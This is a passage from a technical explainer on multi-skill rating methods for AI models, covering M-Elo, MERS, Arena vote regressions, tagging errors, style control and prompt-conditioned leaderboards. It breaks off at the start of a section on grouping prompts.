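| Chance on mathematics with writing | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Chance on coding with writing | 52% | 58% | 60% |
| Expected squared error | 0.2371 | 0.2390 | 0.2405 |

M-Elo estimates the gap between mathematics and writing at 0.30 (52 Elo points), when the true gap is 1.2 (209 Elo points). Yet its predictions are off by at most about five percentage points, and its squared error is less than 1% above the minimum. The last row alone barely distinguishes the three profiles.

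M-Elo updates each skill's rating as if the item tested only that skill, so the mathematics rating also reflects the other two skills. Half of the student's results on mathematics items came from items that also tested coding, and half from items that also tested writing. The mathematics rating is therefore about one half mathematics, one quarter coding and one quarter writing. The other ratings are mixed in the same way, so the gap between any two ratings is about a quarter of the true gap between the skills.

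We can also calculate how well such blends would rank the students on one skill. For comparison, we include ordinary Elo, which settles near the average of the three skills.

| Correlation between the true skills | M-Elo rating and true skill | Ordinary Elo rating and true skill |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.82 | 0.58 |
| 0.2 | 0.85 | 0.68 |
| 0.4 | 0.89 | 0.77 |
| 0.6 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.93 |

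The M-Elo column agrees with the ceiling of 0.96 in the simulation. When the skills have a correlation of 0.6, M-Elo's calculated squared error is 0.0014 above that of a perfect profile, and ordinary Elo's is 0.0025 above. Vermeiren and colleagues measured differences of 0.0015 and 0.0028 from MERS in that condition. Only the differences are usable here, because their published errors of around 0.15 are lower than they should be. With the weights and difficulties they describe, even a method that knew every true skill should have an error of about 0.186.

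High correlations with the true skills are weak evidence that a method can tell the skills apart. Ordinary Elo, in the last row of the table, gives each student a single rating for all three skills, yet its ratings have a correlation of 0.93 with the true values of each skill. When most people who are good at one skill are also good at the others, a method can rank them accurately on each skill without identifying anyone's strengths and weaknesses. A better check is to compare the estimated gaps between each student's skills with the true gaps.

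The design was also an unusually difficult test for M-Elo because every item needed two skills. In the algebra courses, most items had only one tag, and these would have moved the ratings back towards the true skills. M-Elo's profiles there may have been reasonable, but nobody could check them.

Park and colleagues reported a much larger effect on predictions. In their simulations, ordinary Elo had an AUC of only about 0.53, against 0.79 to 0.81 for MERS. Both methods were given the true difficulty of every item, and by a rough calculation those difficulties alone should produce an AUC of about 0.69 in the set where each item needed one skill. Using a single rating therefore probably doesn't explain the whole gap, and some other problem lowered Elo's AUC.

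### What wrong tags do to the ratings

So far the methods had the correct tag matrix. Vermeiren and colleagues also ran them with two kinds of mistake in it.

In the first run, the tags listed the right skills but gave them the wrong weights. The methods weighted both skills equally, when the true share of one ranged from 0.2 to 0.8. This made little difference to MERS, because the true shares averaged one half and the errors on different items largely cancelled out. The errors would not have cancelled out if coding had always counted for more than its tag implied.

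The second run had wrong tags on 30% of the items. An item tagged for mathematics and coding might really need only mathematics, only coding, one of the two plus writing, or all three. These mistakes did more damage. MERS now underestimated strong students in particular, and the size of the error depended on how closely the skills were correlated. It still ranked students in nearly the right order and predicted slightly better than M-Elo, though it had lost most of its lead.

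The reasoning behind the blends suggests that, with 30% of the tags wrong in this way, MERS would settle on ratings that show about 76% of any true gap between two skills. The gap of 1.2 between mathematics and writing would appear as 0.91. The correlation between ratings and true skills would still be about 0.99, so the shrinkage would barely affect a check on rank order. The share of the gap that M-Elo shows would fall from 25% to 19%. Vermeiren and colleagues likewise found that wrong tags made little difference to M-Elo's bias, and they suggest that its estimates were already too poor to get much worse.

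MERS therefore gives a much better profile with nearly a third of its tags wrong than M-Elo does with perfect tags, at least when every item needs two skills. But the tagging mistakes in the simulation were random and fell equally on all three skills. A person or program that tags thousands of items is likely to repeat the same mistake, such as tagging every question that contains a line of code as coding. Such errors would push one rating in a particular direction, and the simulation doesn't cover them.

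With real answers, bad tags can be detected only through the predictions, where the differences are small. Nižnan, Papoušek and Pelánek tested whether such small differences show which tags are better in *Exploring the Role of Small Differences in Predictive Accuracy using Simulated Data*. They simulated 5,000 students with two unrelated skills and 200 items that each needed one skill, then tagged the items in many ways, some more accurate than others. More accurate tags gave lower prediction errors. With too little data, the less accurate tags sometimes had the lower error, but whenever a difference was statistically significant, however small, the method with the lower error had the better tags.

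Small differences in prediction also affected which items each method chose for students. The team had each method choose 50 of the 200 items for every student, aiming for a set success rate, and counted how many matched the choices of a method that knew the true skills. On average, random choice matched 12.5 items and ordinary Elo, which uses a single rating, matched 24.2. Separate ratings matched 30.4 with correct tags and still matched 28.5 when a quarter of the items were assigned to the wrong skill.

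The comparison can be misleading if one of the methods also chose the items. When Elo with the wrong tags picked the questions, it predicted the answers about as well as Elo with the right tags, so the comparison did not reveal its mistakes. When the method that knew the true skills picked them, even a constant prediction for every answer looked competitive, because well-chosen questions have the least predictable outcomes. The geography answers came from a program that used ordinary Elo to choose its questions, so the small gain from separate ratings in that study may be an underestimate. Data from randomly chosen items, or from a benchmark where every model answers every question, would give a fairer comparison.

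## How can skill ratings be fitted to votes between two models?

The methods so far match a student against an item. In an arena, the opponent is another model, which makes the formula simpler.

### Difficulty cancels and the skills remain

Suppose model A has a rating a_k on each skill k, and model B has b_k. They answer an item with tag weights w_k and difficulty d. Under the compensatory model, A's odds of being right are e^(Σ w_k a_k − d), and B's are e^(Σ w_k b_k − d). When exactly one of them is right, the difficulty cancels as it did with a single strength per model, leaving

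ln(p / (1 − p)) = Σ w_k (a_k − b_k)

The log-odds of a win are therefore the sum of the gaps between the two models' skill ratings, each multiplied by its tag weight. For an item with a single tag of weight 1, this is the Bradley–Terry model.

The mathematics ratings now account for the advantage that a model good at mathematics has on a geometry problem, so the difficulty d only has to cover what makes the problem hard for every model, such as awkward wording. The formula still leaves out any advantage that no tag describes. For example, if a prompt is in Basque and only A knows Basque, the formula omits A's advantage unless there is a tag for the language.

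Many arena prompts have no right answer. Applying the formula to them means assuming that voters' preferences depend on the skill gaps in the same way as the chance of being right does.

Fitting skill ratings to votes doesn't require estimating each prompt's difficulty, so even a vote on a prompt that only one visitor typed can contribute to the ratings, as long as the prompt has tags.

When a prompt needs more than one skill, the model's skill gaps can be added or averaged, the same choice that separated MERS from M-Elo. If model A leads model B by 1.0 on mathematics and trails by 0.6 on coding, then on a prompt that needs both, adding the gaps gives A a lead of 0.4 and a 60% chance of winning. Averaging them gives a lead of 0.2 and a 55% chance. Votes on mixed prompts can show which method is more accurate. The examples below add the gaps, so every tag has a weight of 1.

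### Updating both models after a vote

The gradient argument for MERS gives the update here too. Let y be 1 if A wins and 0 if B wins. Raising b_k lowers the log-odds by as much as raising a_k increases them, so the two models' ratings move in opposite directions:

new a_k = a_k + K × w_k × (y − p)

new b_k = b_k − K × w_k × (y − p)

MERS can be fitted to votes between two models by replacing the item's difficulty with the opponent's skills. Suppose model A is rated 0.5 in mathematics and −0.3 in coding, model B is rated −0.5 and 0.3, and the update factor K is 0.2. On a prompt that needs both skills, A has a 60% chance of winning. If B wins, both of A's ratings fall by 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.12, and both of B's rise by 0.12. A's lead in mathematics shrinks from 1.0 to 0.76, and its deficit in coding grows from 0.6 to 0.84.

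The predicted log-odds for the next prompt of this kind drop from 0.4 to −0.08, twice as far as they would after an equally surprising vote on a single-tag prompt. With six tags, they would move six times as far as with one. A value of K that works for prompts with one tag can therefore be much too large for prompts with many.

Over many votes on mixed prompts, M-Elo would again move A's skill ratings closer together, lowering the mathematics rating and raising the coding rating. The shared error y − p is therefore the better choice here too.

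*Is Elo Rating Reliable?* (2025) gives some theoretical support for such updates. It treats ordinary Elo as online gradient descent, which guarantees that, over a long run, Elo's predictions will not be much worse on average than those of the best fixed ratings. The guarantee holds even if the contestants don't obey the Bradley–Terry model. But the study also found that ordinary Elo often predicted results better than more complex systems when there were few matches per contestant, which is a reason for caution about splitting each model's rating into ten. One of those systems, mElo, was designed for contests that a single strength per player can't describe, and is a different method from M-Elo.

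As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study that applies M-Elo or the MERS of Park and colleagues to AI models. In *Polyrating*, Dekoninck, Baader and Vechev (2024) considered other rating systems, including a later one by Abdi and colleagues, and judged them "not directly applicable" to language models. They objected that these systems ignore the biases of people who compare chatbots. They also considered an approximate update unnecessary, because an arena has few enough models for an exact fit.

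*Style Over Substance* (2023), a paper on language models, also uses the abbreviation MERS, but for a different method called the Multi-Elo Rating System. This system rates each answer on separate criteria, such as accuracy and helpfulness. Each criterion has its own results, so the system doesn't need to divide one result among several skills.

The most similar methods in use come from the Arena team. Angelopoulos and colleagues describe an online update that can rate several kinds of thing at once, and RedTeam Arena used it to rate models, target phrases and players together. Agent Arena used the batch version to rate models, tools and frameworks. The batch version is also better for skill ratings, for the same reasons Arena gave up Elo.

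### Fitting all the votes together

Avelar Menendez, Liu and Dai (2026), in *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification*, fitted such a model to Arena votes. Theirs is a contextual Bradley–Terry model, in which a model's strength depends on the prompt:

strength of model i = β_0i + Σ x_k β_ik

Here x_k is 1 if the prompt has tag k and 0 if it doesn't. Model i's strength on a prompt is its general term β_0i, which applies to every prompt, plus the coefficient β_ik for each tag the prompt has. The log-odds that A beats B are A's strength minus B's, which equals the difference between their general terms plus the differences between their coefficients for the prompt's tags.

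Estimating the coefficients takes the same logistic regression as an ordinary leaderboard, with more columns. These are the entries for votes between A and B when there are two tags:

| Tags on the prompt | A general | A mathematics | A coding | B general | B mathematics | B coding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | +1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Mathematics | +1 | +1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Coding | +1 | 0 | +1 | −1 | 0 | −1 |
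| Both | +1 | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |

Avelar Menendez and colleagues used ten models and ten tags from a dataset of about 140,000 votes. A prompt could have several tags. For example, a request for brand names that combine Lego with CV writing had three of the tags: domain knowledge, specificity and technical accuracy. Each model has one general term and ten tag coefficients, for a total of 110 parameters across the ten models. The researchers left out ties and counted each turn of a longer conversation as a separate vote.

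Arena already adds columns to its regression for differences in length and formatting between the two answers, so that a model gets less credit for winning through presentation. LMArena's *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* describes this method, called style control, and *What Wins a Vote?* (2026) does the same for a French arena. Both use one length coefficient for all models, which measures how much voters like long answers. To find out which models have a skill, the regression needs a separate coefficient for each model.

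The x_k can be tags or other properties of the prompt, such as its length, which Avelar Menendez and colleagues also tried. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* (2025) trains a language model to produce the strengths directly from the prompt's text.

### What the votes can't determine

In the contextual model, as in an ordinary leaderboard, the votes determine only differences between models, both in the general terms and in the coefficients for each tag. If every model's mathematics coefficient rose by 5, every gap in mathematics would stay the same. Avelar Menendez and colleagues therefore require the general terms to sum to zero across the models, and likewise the coefficients for each tag. With ten tags, these 11 constraints leave 99 free coefficients.

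Because the constraints make the coefficients for each tag average zero across models, each coefficient is relative to the average model in the comparison. A coefficient of +0.5 for mathematics means that the tag helps a model by 0.5 more than it helps the average model. The coefficients would still average zero if every model were very bad at mathematics. Adding a few models that excel at mathematics would lower the mathematics coefficients of all the others, even though those models hadn't changed. The votes can show that model A is further ahead of model B in mathematics than in coding, but not that A is better at mathematics than at coding.

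The votes with each tag also have to link all the models, directly or through a chain of votes. Links that rely on votes with other tags aren't enough. Suppose A and B are compared with C and D on writing prompts but never on mathematics prompts. We could then add 1 to the mathematics coefficients of A and B and subtract 1 from those of C and D. The coefficients would still sum to zero, and no prediction for the recorded votes would change.

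A third difficulty is that we can't separate the general term from the tag coefficients if every prompt has exactly one tag. We could then add 0.3 to A's general term and subtract 0.3 from each of its tag coefficients without changing any prediction (and do the opposite for B, to keep the sums at zero). To avoid this, some prompts must have no tags or several.

The ranking by general terms is the predicted ranking on a prompt with none of the ten tags. Avelar Menendez and colleagues call it "intrinsic", which misleadingly suggests a model's underlying quality. It also differs from the overall score, which averages over all the prompts that visitors typed, whatever their tags. If few prompts are untagged, the intrinsic rating is mostly an extrapolation from tagged prompts.

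The pair from the earlier example shows how sensitive the coefficients are to results on mixed prompts. A leads by 1.0 on mathematics alone and trails by 0.6 on coding alone. If the skills add, A leads by 0.4 on mixed prompts, and the fit gives a general gap of zero and tag gaps of +1.0 for mathematics and −0.6 for coding. If the skills average, A leads by 0.2 on mixed prompts. The model still fits perfectly, but the tag gaps become +0.8 and −0.8, and A gains a general or "intrinsic" lead of 0.2, which is 35 Elo points, even though its results on single-skill prompts are unchanged and the votes include no untagged prompts.

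It is therefore safer to report the sum of the general term and the tag coefficient, which is the predicted strength on a prompt with only that tag. This gives the correct gaps of +1.0 and −0.6 in both cases. Avelar Menendez and colleagues do this in their single-category rankings.

The assumption that the gaps add matters more for prompts with many tags. The researchers' composite prompt type for complex coding tasks, for example, has six. If one model led another by 0.3 on each of the six and the general terms were equal, the fit would predict a lead of 1.8, or an 86% chance of winning. Dekoninck and colleagues show how to relax the assumption. For coding questions in Chinese, they add a term for Chinese, a term for code and a third term that applies only when a prompt has both. With enough such prompts, the third term measures how far the real gap is from the sum of the other two.

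### A joint fit and two separate fits

A simpler way to get a rating for each skill is to compute an ordinary leaderboard from only the votes with that skill's tag. This is a separate fit for each skill, whereas the contextual model is a joint fit that estimates all the ratings in one regression. The two methods can give considerably different ratings when prompts have several tags.

Suppose a third of the votes between A and B are on mathematics only, a third on coding only and a third on both:

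| Prompts | A's lead in log-odds | A's share of wins |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics only | +1.0 | 73.1% |
| Coding only | −0.6 | 35.4% |
| Both | +0.4 | 59.9% |

The mathematics leaderboard uses the first and third rows. A wins 66.5% of those votes, which gives it a lead of 119 Elo points. The coding leaderboard uses the second and third rows, where A wins 47.7%, so A trails by 16 points. The joint fit treats the three kinds of prompt separately and finds the ratings that fit all three.

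| | Separate fits | Joint fit and true gap |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +119 | +174 |
| Coding | −16 | −104 |
| Difference between the two | 135 | 278 |

Across all the votes, A leads B by 43 points. B wins nearly two thirds of the votes on coding alone, yet anyone reading the separate leaderboards would conclude that A is about as good at coding and clearly better at mathematics.

The separate coding leaderboard is wrong because it attributes every result on a mixed prompt to coding, even though A wins most of those votes because of its mathematics. M-Elo has the same flaw, since it updates each skill as if that skill alone had decided the result. Without its tag weight and normalising factor, and with small steps, M-Elo would settle at exactly +119 and −16 on these votes, because it would in effect compute the separate fits one vote at a time.

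More votes don't remove this error, because it comes from the mix of prompts. If 60% of the votes were on mixed prompts and 20% on each skill alone, the separate fits would put A ahead by 94 points in mathematics and by 26 in coding, where B is actually ahead. If no prompt had both tags, the separate fits would be correct.

Still, a separate leaderboard is useful to someone whose coding prompts involve mathematics as often as those of Arena's visitors. They should expect A to win 47.7% of the time, as the leaderboard implies. It only misleads people who take it as a measure of coding skill, or whose prompts are mixed differently.

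The joint fit also depends on its tags. If half the mathematics tags were missing, the fit would again credit some of A's mathematical advantage to coding. Its estimates are also less certain than those of a separate fit to the same votes, because it must estimate each skill's share of the credit.

### Leaderboards with different zeros

Separate fits have another problem, which arises even when no prompt has more than one tag. Each leaderboard has its own arbitrary zero, so somebody has to decide how to line them up. Arena used to do this by giving one model, Mixtral 8x7B, a rating of 1114 on every leaderboard. Dekoninck and colleagues compared the result with a joint fit of their own. Polyrating gives each model a base rating plus a modifier for each task, and it uses a prior, a starting assumption that modifiers are probably small. The modifiers for prompts in Chinese were:

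| Model | Separate fits | Joint fit |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | +52 | −3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | +45 | −19 |
| Yi-Large | +84 | +37 |
| Llama 3 70B | −32 | −51 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 0 | −37 |

Mixtral was relatively weak in Chinese, so holding its rating fixed raised almost every other model's Chinese rating. As a result, 94 of the 114 models appeared to do better in Chinese than overall. In the joint fit only 47 did, and the 13 models with the largest gains were all from Chinese companies.

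This shift doesn't affect comparisons within a leaderboard. With the modifiers added to the published base ratings, GPT-4o leads Yi-Large in Chinese by 18 points in the separate fits and by 20 in the joint fit. The shift matters when someone reads across a row to see where a model is strong.

Dekoninck and colleagues present their prior as the solution, since it stops the ratings for a task from shifting up or down together. But the zero point it sets is also a convention. Raising all the modifiers for one task by the same amount changes no prediction, so only the prior fixes their overall level, and it does so by pulling their average to zero. Avelar Menendez and colleagues impose the same constraint directly. Using the average is more sensible than relying on Mixtral, but it still compares each model only with the others on the leaderboard, a limitation Dekoninck and colleagues acknowledge.

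Unlike the constraint, the prior also pulls each modifier towards zero, most strongly where there are few votes. This steadies the ratings for rare tasks, but it can make a specialist look like a generalist until there are enough votes.

### Using benchmark answers directly

The simplest way to use a benchmark's right and wrong answers is to treat each model as a person taking a test. *LiveCodeBench Pro* (2025) does this with problems from Codeforces, a site for programming contests. Codeforces rates problems on the same scale as its human contestants, and a contestant has a 50% chance of solving a problem with the same rating. *LiveCodeBench Pro* then estimates the rating that best explains which problems a model solved, starting from a bell-shaped prior. *Assessing the Impact of Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Algorithmic Problem-Solving* (2026) uses the same method.

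In the *LiveCodeBench Pro* formula, a model's rating depends on the difficulties of the problems it attempted and on how many it solved, but not on which ones it solved. Two models that each solve 40 of the same 100 problems get the same rating, even if one solved the 40 hardest. According to the paper, a model that solves harder problems gets a higher rating than one with the same pass rate on easier problems, but this is true only if the two models attempted different problems.

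A tag-weighted sum of skill ratings replaces the single rating, as in MERS, and one regression estimates every skill. Most benchmarks don't come with known difficulties, so the regression must estimate them too. *AGI-Elo* rates test cases and models together, but without separate skills.

Estimating a difficulty for every question can distort the ratings when there are few models. With two models, only questions that exactly one of them gets right help estimate the gap between their ratings. The best-fitting difficulty for such a question lies halfway between the two ratings, so the fit treats each model as only half the gap away from the question. To match the observed results, it has to make the gap twice its true size, however many questions there are. The exaggeration shrinks as models are added, to roughly 4% with 29 models.

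### Turning benchmark answers into votes

Pairwise results avoid that distortion because question difficulty cancels out and doesn't have to be estimated. In *DiagnosticIQ*, De Silva, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested 29 models on questions about industrial maintenance. For each question and each pair of models, they recorded a win if only one model was right, and nothing otherwise. They then fitted a Bradley–Terry model to the wins. For skill ratings, each win would take the tags of its question.

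The 29 models form 406 pairs, and 5,180 questions give about 2.1 million comparisons. Of these, 633,252, or 30%, produced a winner. The fit discards the other 70% because the derivation at the start of this section applies only to questions that exactly one of the two models gets right.

Dekoninck and colleagues instead count a question that both models get right, or both get wrong, as a draw, which makes the rating gaps too small. Suppose model A answers 90% of a set of equally difficult questions correctly and model B answers 80%. Their log-odds differ by 0.81, or 141 Elo points. A alone is right on 18% of the questions and B alone on 8%, and the ratio of 18 to 8 gives the same 141 points. If each of the remaining 74% counts as half a win for both models, A's score is 55% and its lead falls to 35 points. On harder questions, where A gets 50% right and B 31%, the same true gap would appear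 as 68 points.

Dekoninck and colleagues noticed that easy benchmarks bunched the models together, so they added a fitted factor to spread them out. Leaving out draws would remove one cause of the bunching, but benchmark gaps might still need rescaling to match the gaps in human votes.

The large number of pairwise results can make ratings look more precise than they are. DiagnosticIQ's 633,252 wins all come from about 150,000 answers, and a single question that 14 models get right and 15 get wrong produces 210 of them. De Silva and colleagues therefore calculated their margins of error by resampling whole questions. With those margins, Claude Opus 4.6, at an Elo rating of 1727, had a clear lead over GPT-5.4, at 1692.

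But the questions were not independent either, because the researchers had generated all 5,180 from 118 maintenance rules, and a model that got one question about a rule right usually got the others right too. They estimated that the questions contained only as much information as about 130 independent ones. When they counted each rule once, they found no significant difference between any two of the four best models. Anyone estimating skill ratings from such a benchmark would likewise need to resample all the questions about a rule together, and would have very little evidence about a skill that only a few rules test.

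## What must the tags get right, and can skills be learned without them?

The joint fit recovers the true gaps only if five assumptions hold: every tag is correct, none is missing, each has the right weight, strength in one skill makes up for weakness in another, and the tags don't always occur together. Real tags break all five to some degree, and bad tags for one skill can distort the estimates for another.

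### What happens when an assumption fails

The table uses the two models from the last example. A leads by 174 Elo points on prompts that need only mathematics and trails by 104 on prompts that need only coding, and the gaps add up on prompts that need both. We also assume that the models are level on all other prompts and that each of the four kinds of prompt gets a quarter of the votes. Each row after the first breaks one assumption and gives the lead that the joint fit would estimate for A.

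| | Neither skill | Mathematics only | Coding only |
|---|---|---|---|
| All assumptions hold | 0 | +174 | −104 |
| One coding tag in three is wrong | +1 | +172 | −69 |
| Half the mathematics tags are missing | +55 | +171 | −45 |
| Coding counts a quarter as much on mixed prompts | −17 | +196 | −86 |
| Coding alone decides mixed prompts | +40 | +126 | −149 |

Wrong tags dilute the estimate of the skill they name. If half of the prompts that don't need coding are tagged as coding anyway, a third of all coding tags are wrong, and B's estimated lead in coding shrinks by about a third.

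Missing mathematics tags hardly affect the mathematics rating, because the prompts that still have the tag are mathematical. But the fit attributes some of A's mathematical strength to coding, which cuts B's coding lead by more than half. A also gains a false lead of 55 points on untagged prompts, because a third of them are mathematics. A skill with no tag at all has the same effect. For example, if coding prompts tend to be long and A is good with long prompts, a fit without a tag for length will attribute that strength to coding.

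The fourth row is about weights. A prompt that needs one line of code has the same coding tag as one that needs a whole program. If the mixed prompts mostly need very little code, the fit overstates A's lead in mathematics and understates B's in coding. These errors go in the same direction, so they don't cancel as random errors would.

### When one skill can't replace another

Suppose a prompt asks for a program that solves a hard equation, so a model has to get both the mathematics and the code right. Model A is rated 3.0 in mathematics and −3.0 in coding, model B is rated zero in both, and each part of the task has a difficulty of zero. Both models' ratings average zero, so the compensatory model gives each a 50% chance of winning.

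In fact, A gets the mathematics right 95% of the time but the code only 5% of the time, so it succeeds at both in 4.5% of attempts. B succeeds at each part half the time and at both in 25% of attempts. When exactly one of them produces a correct program, that model is A only 12% of the time.

More mathematical ability would barely help A. If its mathematics rating rose to 5.0, the compensatory model would give it a 73% chance of winning, but its real success rate would rise only from 4.5% to 4.7%, and its share of the wins to 13%.

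Difficulty no longer cancels on such prompts either. If both parts had a difficulty of 3.0, A's share of the wins would be 35% instead of 12%, so no fixed gap between the two models can describe both versions. Dekoninck and colleagues use an extra term for prompts with two particular tags, which would capture the average effect. But ten tags form 45 pairs, so covering them all would take 45 more coefficients for each model.

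### Tags that occur together

As with students' answers, votes can't separate two skills if every prompt needs both or neither. Tags that usually occur together cause a milder form of this problem. *What Wins a Vote?* shows it with formatting. In its French votes, using more headers than the other answer was associated with 22.3% higher odds of winning when headers were the only formatting feature in the regression. When the regression also included bold text, lists, emoji and code blocks, the figure fell to 9.1%. The figure for lists fell from 16.8% alone to 6.6% in the joint regression. As with separate leaderboards, fitting a feature alone overstates its effect, and even the joint estimate depends on which other features are included.

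Arena's tags overlap in the same way, which may explain some odd results. Avelar Menendez and colleagues rank Mistral Small second of ten models on Creativity and last on Creative Writing, although the margins of error overlap.

### How Arena labels prompts

Arena tags prompts using a checklist of requirements for each category. Its creative-writing category, introduced in 2024, covers prompts that call for imagination, emotional or artistic expression, a personal perspective, or more than factual reporting. "Write a thank-you email" doesn't qualify, but a request for a humorously sarcastic one does. Arena had more than two million prompts at the time, too many to label by hand, so a language model checks whether each one meets enough of the requirements.

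Coding tags follow a simpler rule. A program searches both the prompt and the models' answers for code blocks, commands and the names of programming languages, so a coding tag can depend partly on how the models answered.

To test a labeller, Arena draws 2,000 to 5,000 votes at random and has one or more strong language models label their prompts. It then compares those labels with the ones from a smaller model, which does the bulk of the work without writing out its reasoning. For creative writing, the smaller model was Llama 3.1 70B and the reference was GPT-4o-mini:

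- Accuracy was 96.1%, meaning that the two models agreed on that share of prompts.
- Precision was 66.7%, meaning that GPT-4o-mini confirmed two thirds of the tags that Llama assigned.
- Recall was 96.6%, meaning that Llama found nearly all the prompts that GPT-4o-mini considered creative.

Accuracy is the least informative of these figures because few of the prompts were creative writing. Together, the figures imply a share of only about 7.5%, so a labeller that never used the tag would have been right about 92.5% of the time.

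The precision matters most for a leaderboard computed from the tagged votes, because one in three of them was on some other kind of prompt. Suppose A leads B by 150 points on creative writing prompts and the two are level on everything else. A then wins ⅔ × 0.703 + ⅓ × 0.5 = 63.6% of the tagged votes, so its lead on the leaderboard is only 97 points. If A trails by 150 points on the wrongly tagged prompts, its leaderboard lead shrinks to 47. Collecting more votes narrows the margin of error but does not correct this bias.

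Arena has since improved its labelling. In the test described in LMArena's *A Deep Dive into Recent Arena Data*, a prompt belonged to a category if at least two of four large models said so. The better of the two candidates, DeepSeek-V3, had these results:

| Category | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 87.6% | 85.6% |
| Mathematics | 83.2% | 89.8% |
| Instruction following | 88.6% | 69.8% |
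| Hard prompts | 79.1% | 59.9% |

With a precision of 87.6%, the 150-point lead would appear as about 129 points if the models were equal on other prompts. Part of the improvement may come from the new reference labels, since a 70-billion-parameter Llama model also reached 83.8% in this test. The labeller still missed 40% of hard prompts, and its scores imply that about a quarter of the prompts without the hard-prompt tag were hard.

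The choice of labeller also affects how common a skill appears to be. On instruction following, the Llama candidate had 56.6% precision and 88.6% recall, so it would tag about twice as many prompts as DeepSeek-V3. Arena (2025) attributes a fall in the share of instruction-following prompts to a stricter labeller.

All these scores measure agreement between language models, which may share the same misunderstandings. The earlier request for catchy brand names combining Lego with CV writing has a tag for technical accuracy but none for creativity or creative writing, though most people would probably choose the opposite.

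### What the voter may have judged instead

Even a correct tag describes only the prompt. A visitor who asks for a sorting function may choose the answer with the better code, or the one with clear headings and a longer explanation. The vote counts towards coding in both cases.

In *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents each trained a chatbot, and people compared the chatbots' answers without knowing which chatbot wrote which. The longer answer won 72% of the votes that named a winner. That doesn't prove that length itself persuades people, because a longer answer may also be more complete.

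Presentation could create false differences between skills if it matters more on some subjects than on others. *What Wins a Vote?* estimated the link between bold text and winning separately for 14 subjects. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text than its rival, a fairly typical difference, had 63.7% higher odds of winning on politics (86 Elo points) but only 15.0% higher odds on education (24 points). If bold text really causes those votes, a model that uses that much more of it than an equally knowledgeable rival would seem 61 points better at politics than at education. The estimates for the smaller subjects are imprecise, so this figure is rough.

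### Style control

Style control, Arena's correction for presentation, extends the Bradley–Terry formula:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β + Σ γ_f z_f

α and β are again the models' strengths, z_f is the difference between the two answers in one feature f, and γ_f is how much that difference affects the vote. LMArena started with four features: length, headers, bold text and lists. It measures length in tokens, the word fragments that language models process, and divides the difference between the answers by their total length. An answer of 520 tokens differs from one of 500 by only 2% of the total, while one of 40 tokens differs from one of 20 by 33%. LMArena then rescales the differences so that one unit is one standard deviation.

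The regression estimates the style coefficients and the models' strengths together. According to Huang and colleagues, Arena's 2024 coefficients were 0.249 for length and at most 0.031 for each other feature. If model A wins 60% of its votes against model B, it leads by 70 Elo points. If A's answers are also always one standard deviation longer, style control attributes 43 of those points to length and reduces A's lead to 27.

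When Arena first applied style control, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. Style control has been the default view since May 2025, and Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards with and without it. It can decide a close contest. In *RSI Arena*, NVIDIA's own chatbot led the best agent-trained one by 21 points before style control and by one point after it.

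Style control can't separate length from the qualities that come with it. If a model writes longer coding answers because it explains its choices and includes tests, style control also removes some of the credit for the explanations and tests. LMArena gives the example of step-by-step reasoning, which may make an answer both longer and better.

The correction also can't account for features that nobody has measured. Arena later extended it to the sentiment of the answers and warned that other hidden factors could remain. Vocabulary may be one of them. In the French votes, an answer whose vocabulary was one standard deviation more varied had 16.8% higher odds of winning, even after adjustment for length, formatting and readability.

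Using a single style coefficient for all subjects also distorts skill ratings. Across all subjects in the French votes, one standard deviation more bold text was worth 35 points. Subtracting 35 points everywhere would leave 51 points of bold text's advantage in politics uncorrected and remove 11 too many in education. Estimating the style coefficients separately for each skill would avoid this, but each estimate would use fewer votes.

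There is also no good evidence that the corrected ranking is closer to real ability. *What Wins a Vote?* compared the French rankings with seven benchmarks that don't use votes. Adjusting for formatting slightly lowered the correlation with all seven, although none of the differences was statistically clear. Adjusting for length and language as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places. The study recommends publishing both rankings and running experiments that change an answer's formatting but not its content. Such experiments could show whether bold text itself wins votes.

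### Predicting ratings from the prompt

Tags reduce a prompt to a few yes-or-no labels, and rare subjects often have no tag. SQL database queries, for example, make up only 0.6% of Arena's prompts. *Prompt-to-Leaderboard* instead uses a language model to find the relevant features in the prompt's text.

The researchers took a language model that already understood instructions and replaced its final layer, which normally chooses the next word. The new layer outputs one number for each model on the leaderboard, its predicted strength on the prompt. For a prompt z, the predicted chance that A beats B is

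p = σ(θ_A(z) − θ_B(z))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with strengths that can change completely from one prompt to the next. Training adjusts the language model to make the recorded votes as probable as possible. The largest training set had 1.5 million Arena votes on 130 models.

This method doesn't rely on the contextual model's assumption that skill gaps add up, so it needs no extra term for combinations such as coding questions in Chinese. It can also treat a request for one line of code differently from a request for a whole program.

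The researchers tested it on 41,507 votes held out from training. A single ranking predicted these votes somewhat better than treating all outcomes as equally likely, and the best prompt-specific version improved on the single ranking by several times that amount. The team also used the predictions to choose models. In January 2025 they entered a router on Arena that sent each prompt to whichever of 34 models had the highest predicted strength. The best version of the router scored 1389, compared with 1364 for the strongest single model it could choose.

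The method can still rate a named skill. Someone collects prompts that need the skill, predicts the models' win rates on each prompt, and fits one Bradley–Terry model to those predictions. For mathematics and for Chinese, 100 to 250 prompts were enough to come close to the leaderboard computed from real votes. However, someone has to decide which prompts count as mathematics, and a biased selection would bias the rating.

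One version also uses the "both are bad" votes to give the strengths an absolute zero. It adds an imaginary bad model with a strength of zero, so the chance of a "both are bad" vote is 1 / (1 + e^a + e^b) for models with strengths a and b. That chance is 33% if both strengths are 0 and 6% if both are 2. In principle, this could show that a model is better at mathematics than at coding, which we can't learn from ordinary votes. But Chen and colleagues found that voters have become harder to please, so the meaning of zero would change over time.

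The network learns to predict votes, not to measure skills. If people who ask about politics like bold text, a model that uses a lot of it will get a higher predicted strength on political prompts. The network outputs only the strengths, without the reasons for them.

### Grouping prompts by which models win

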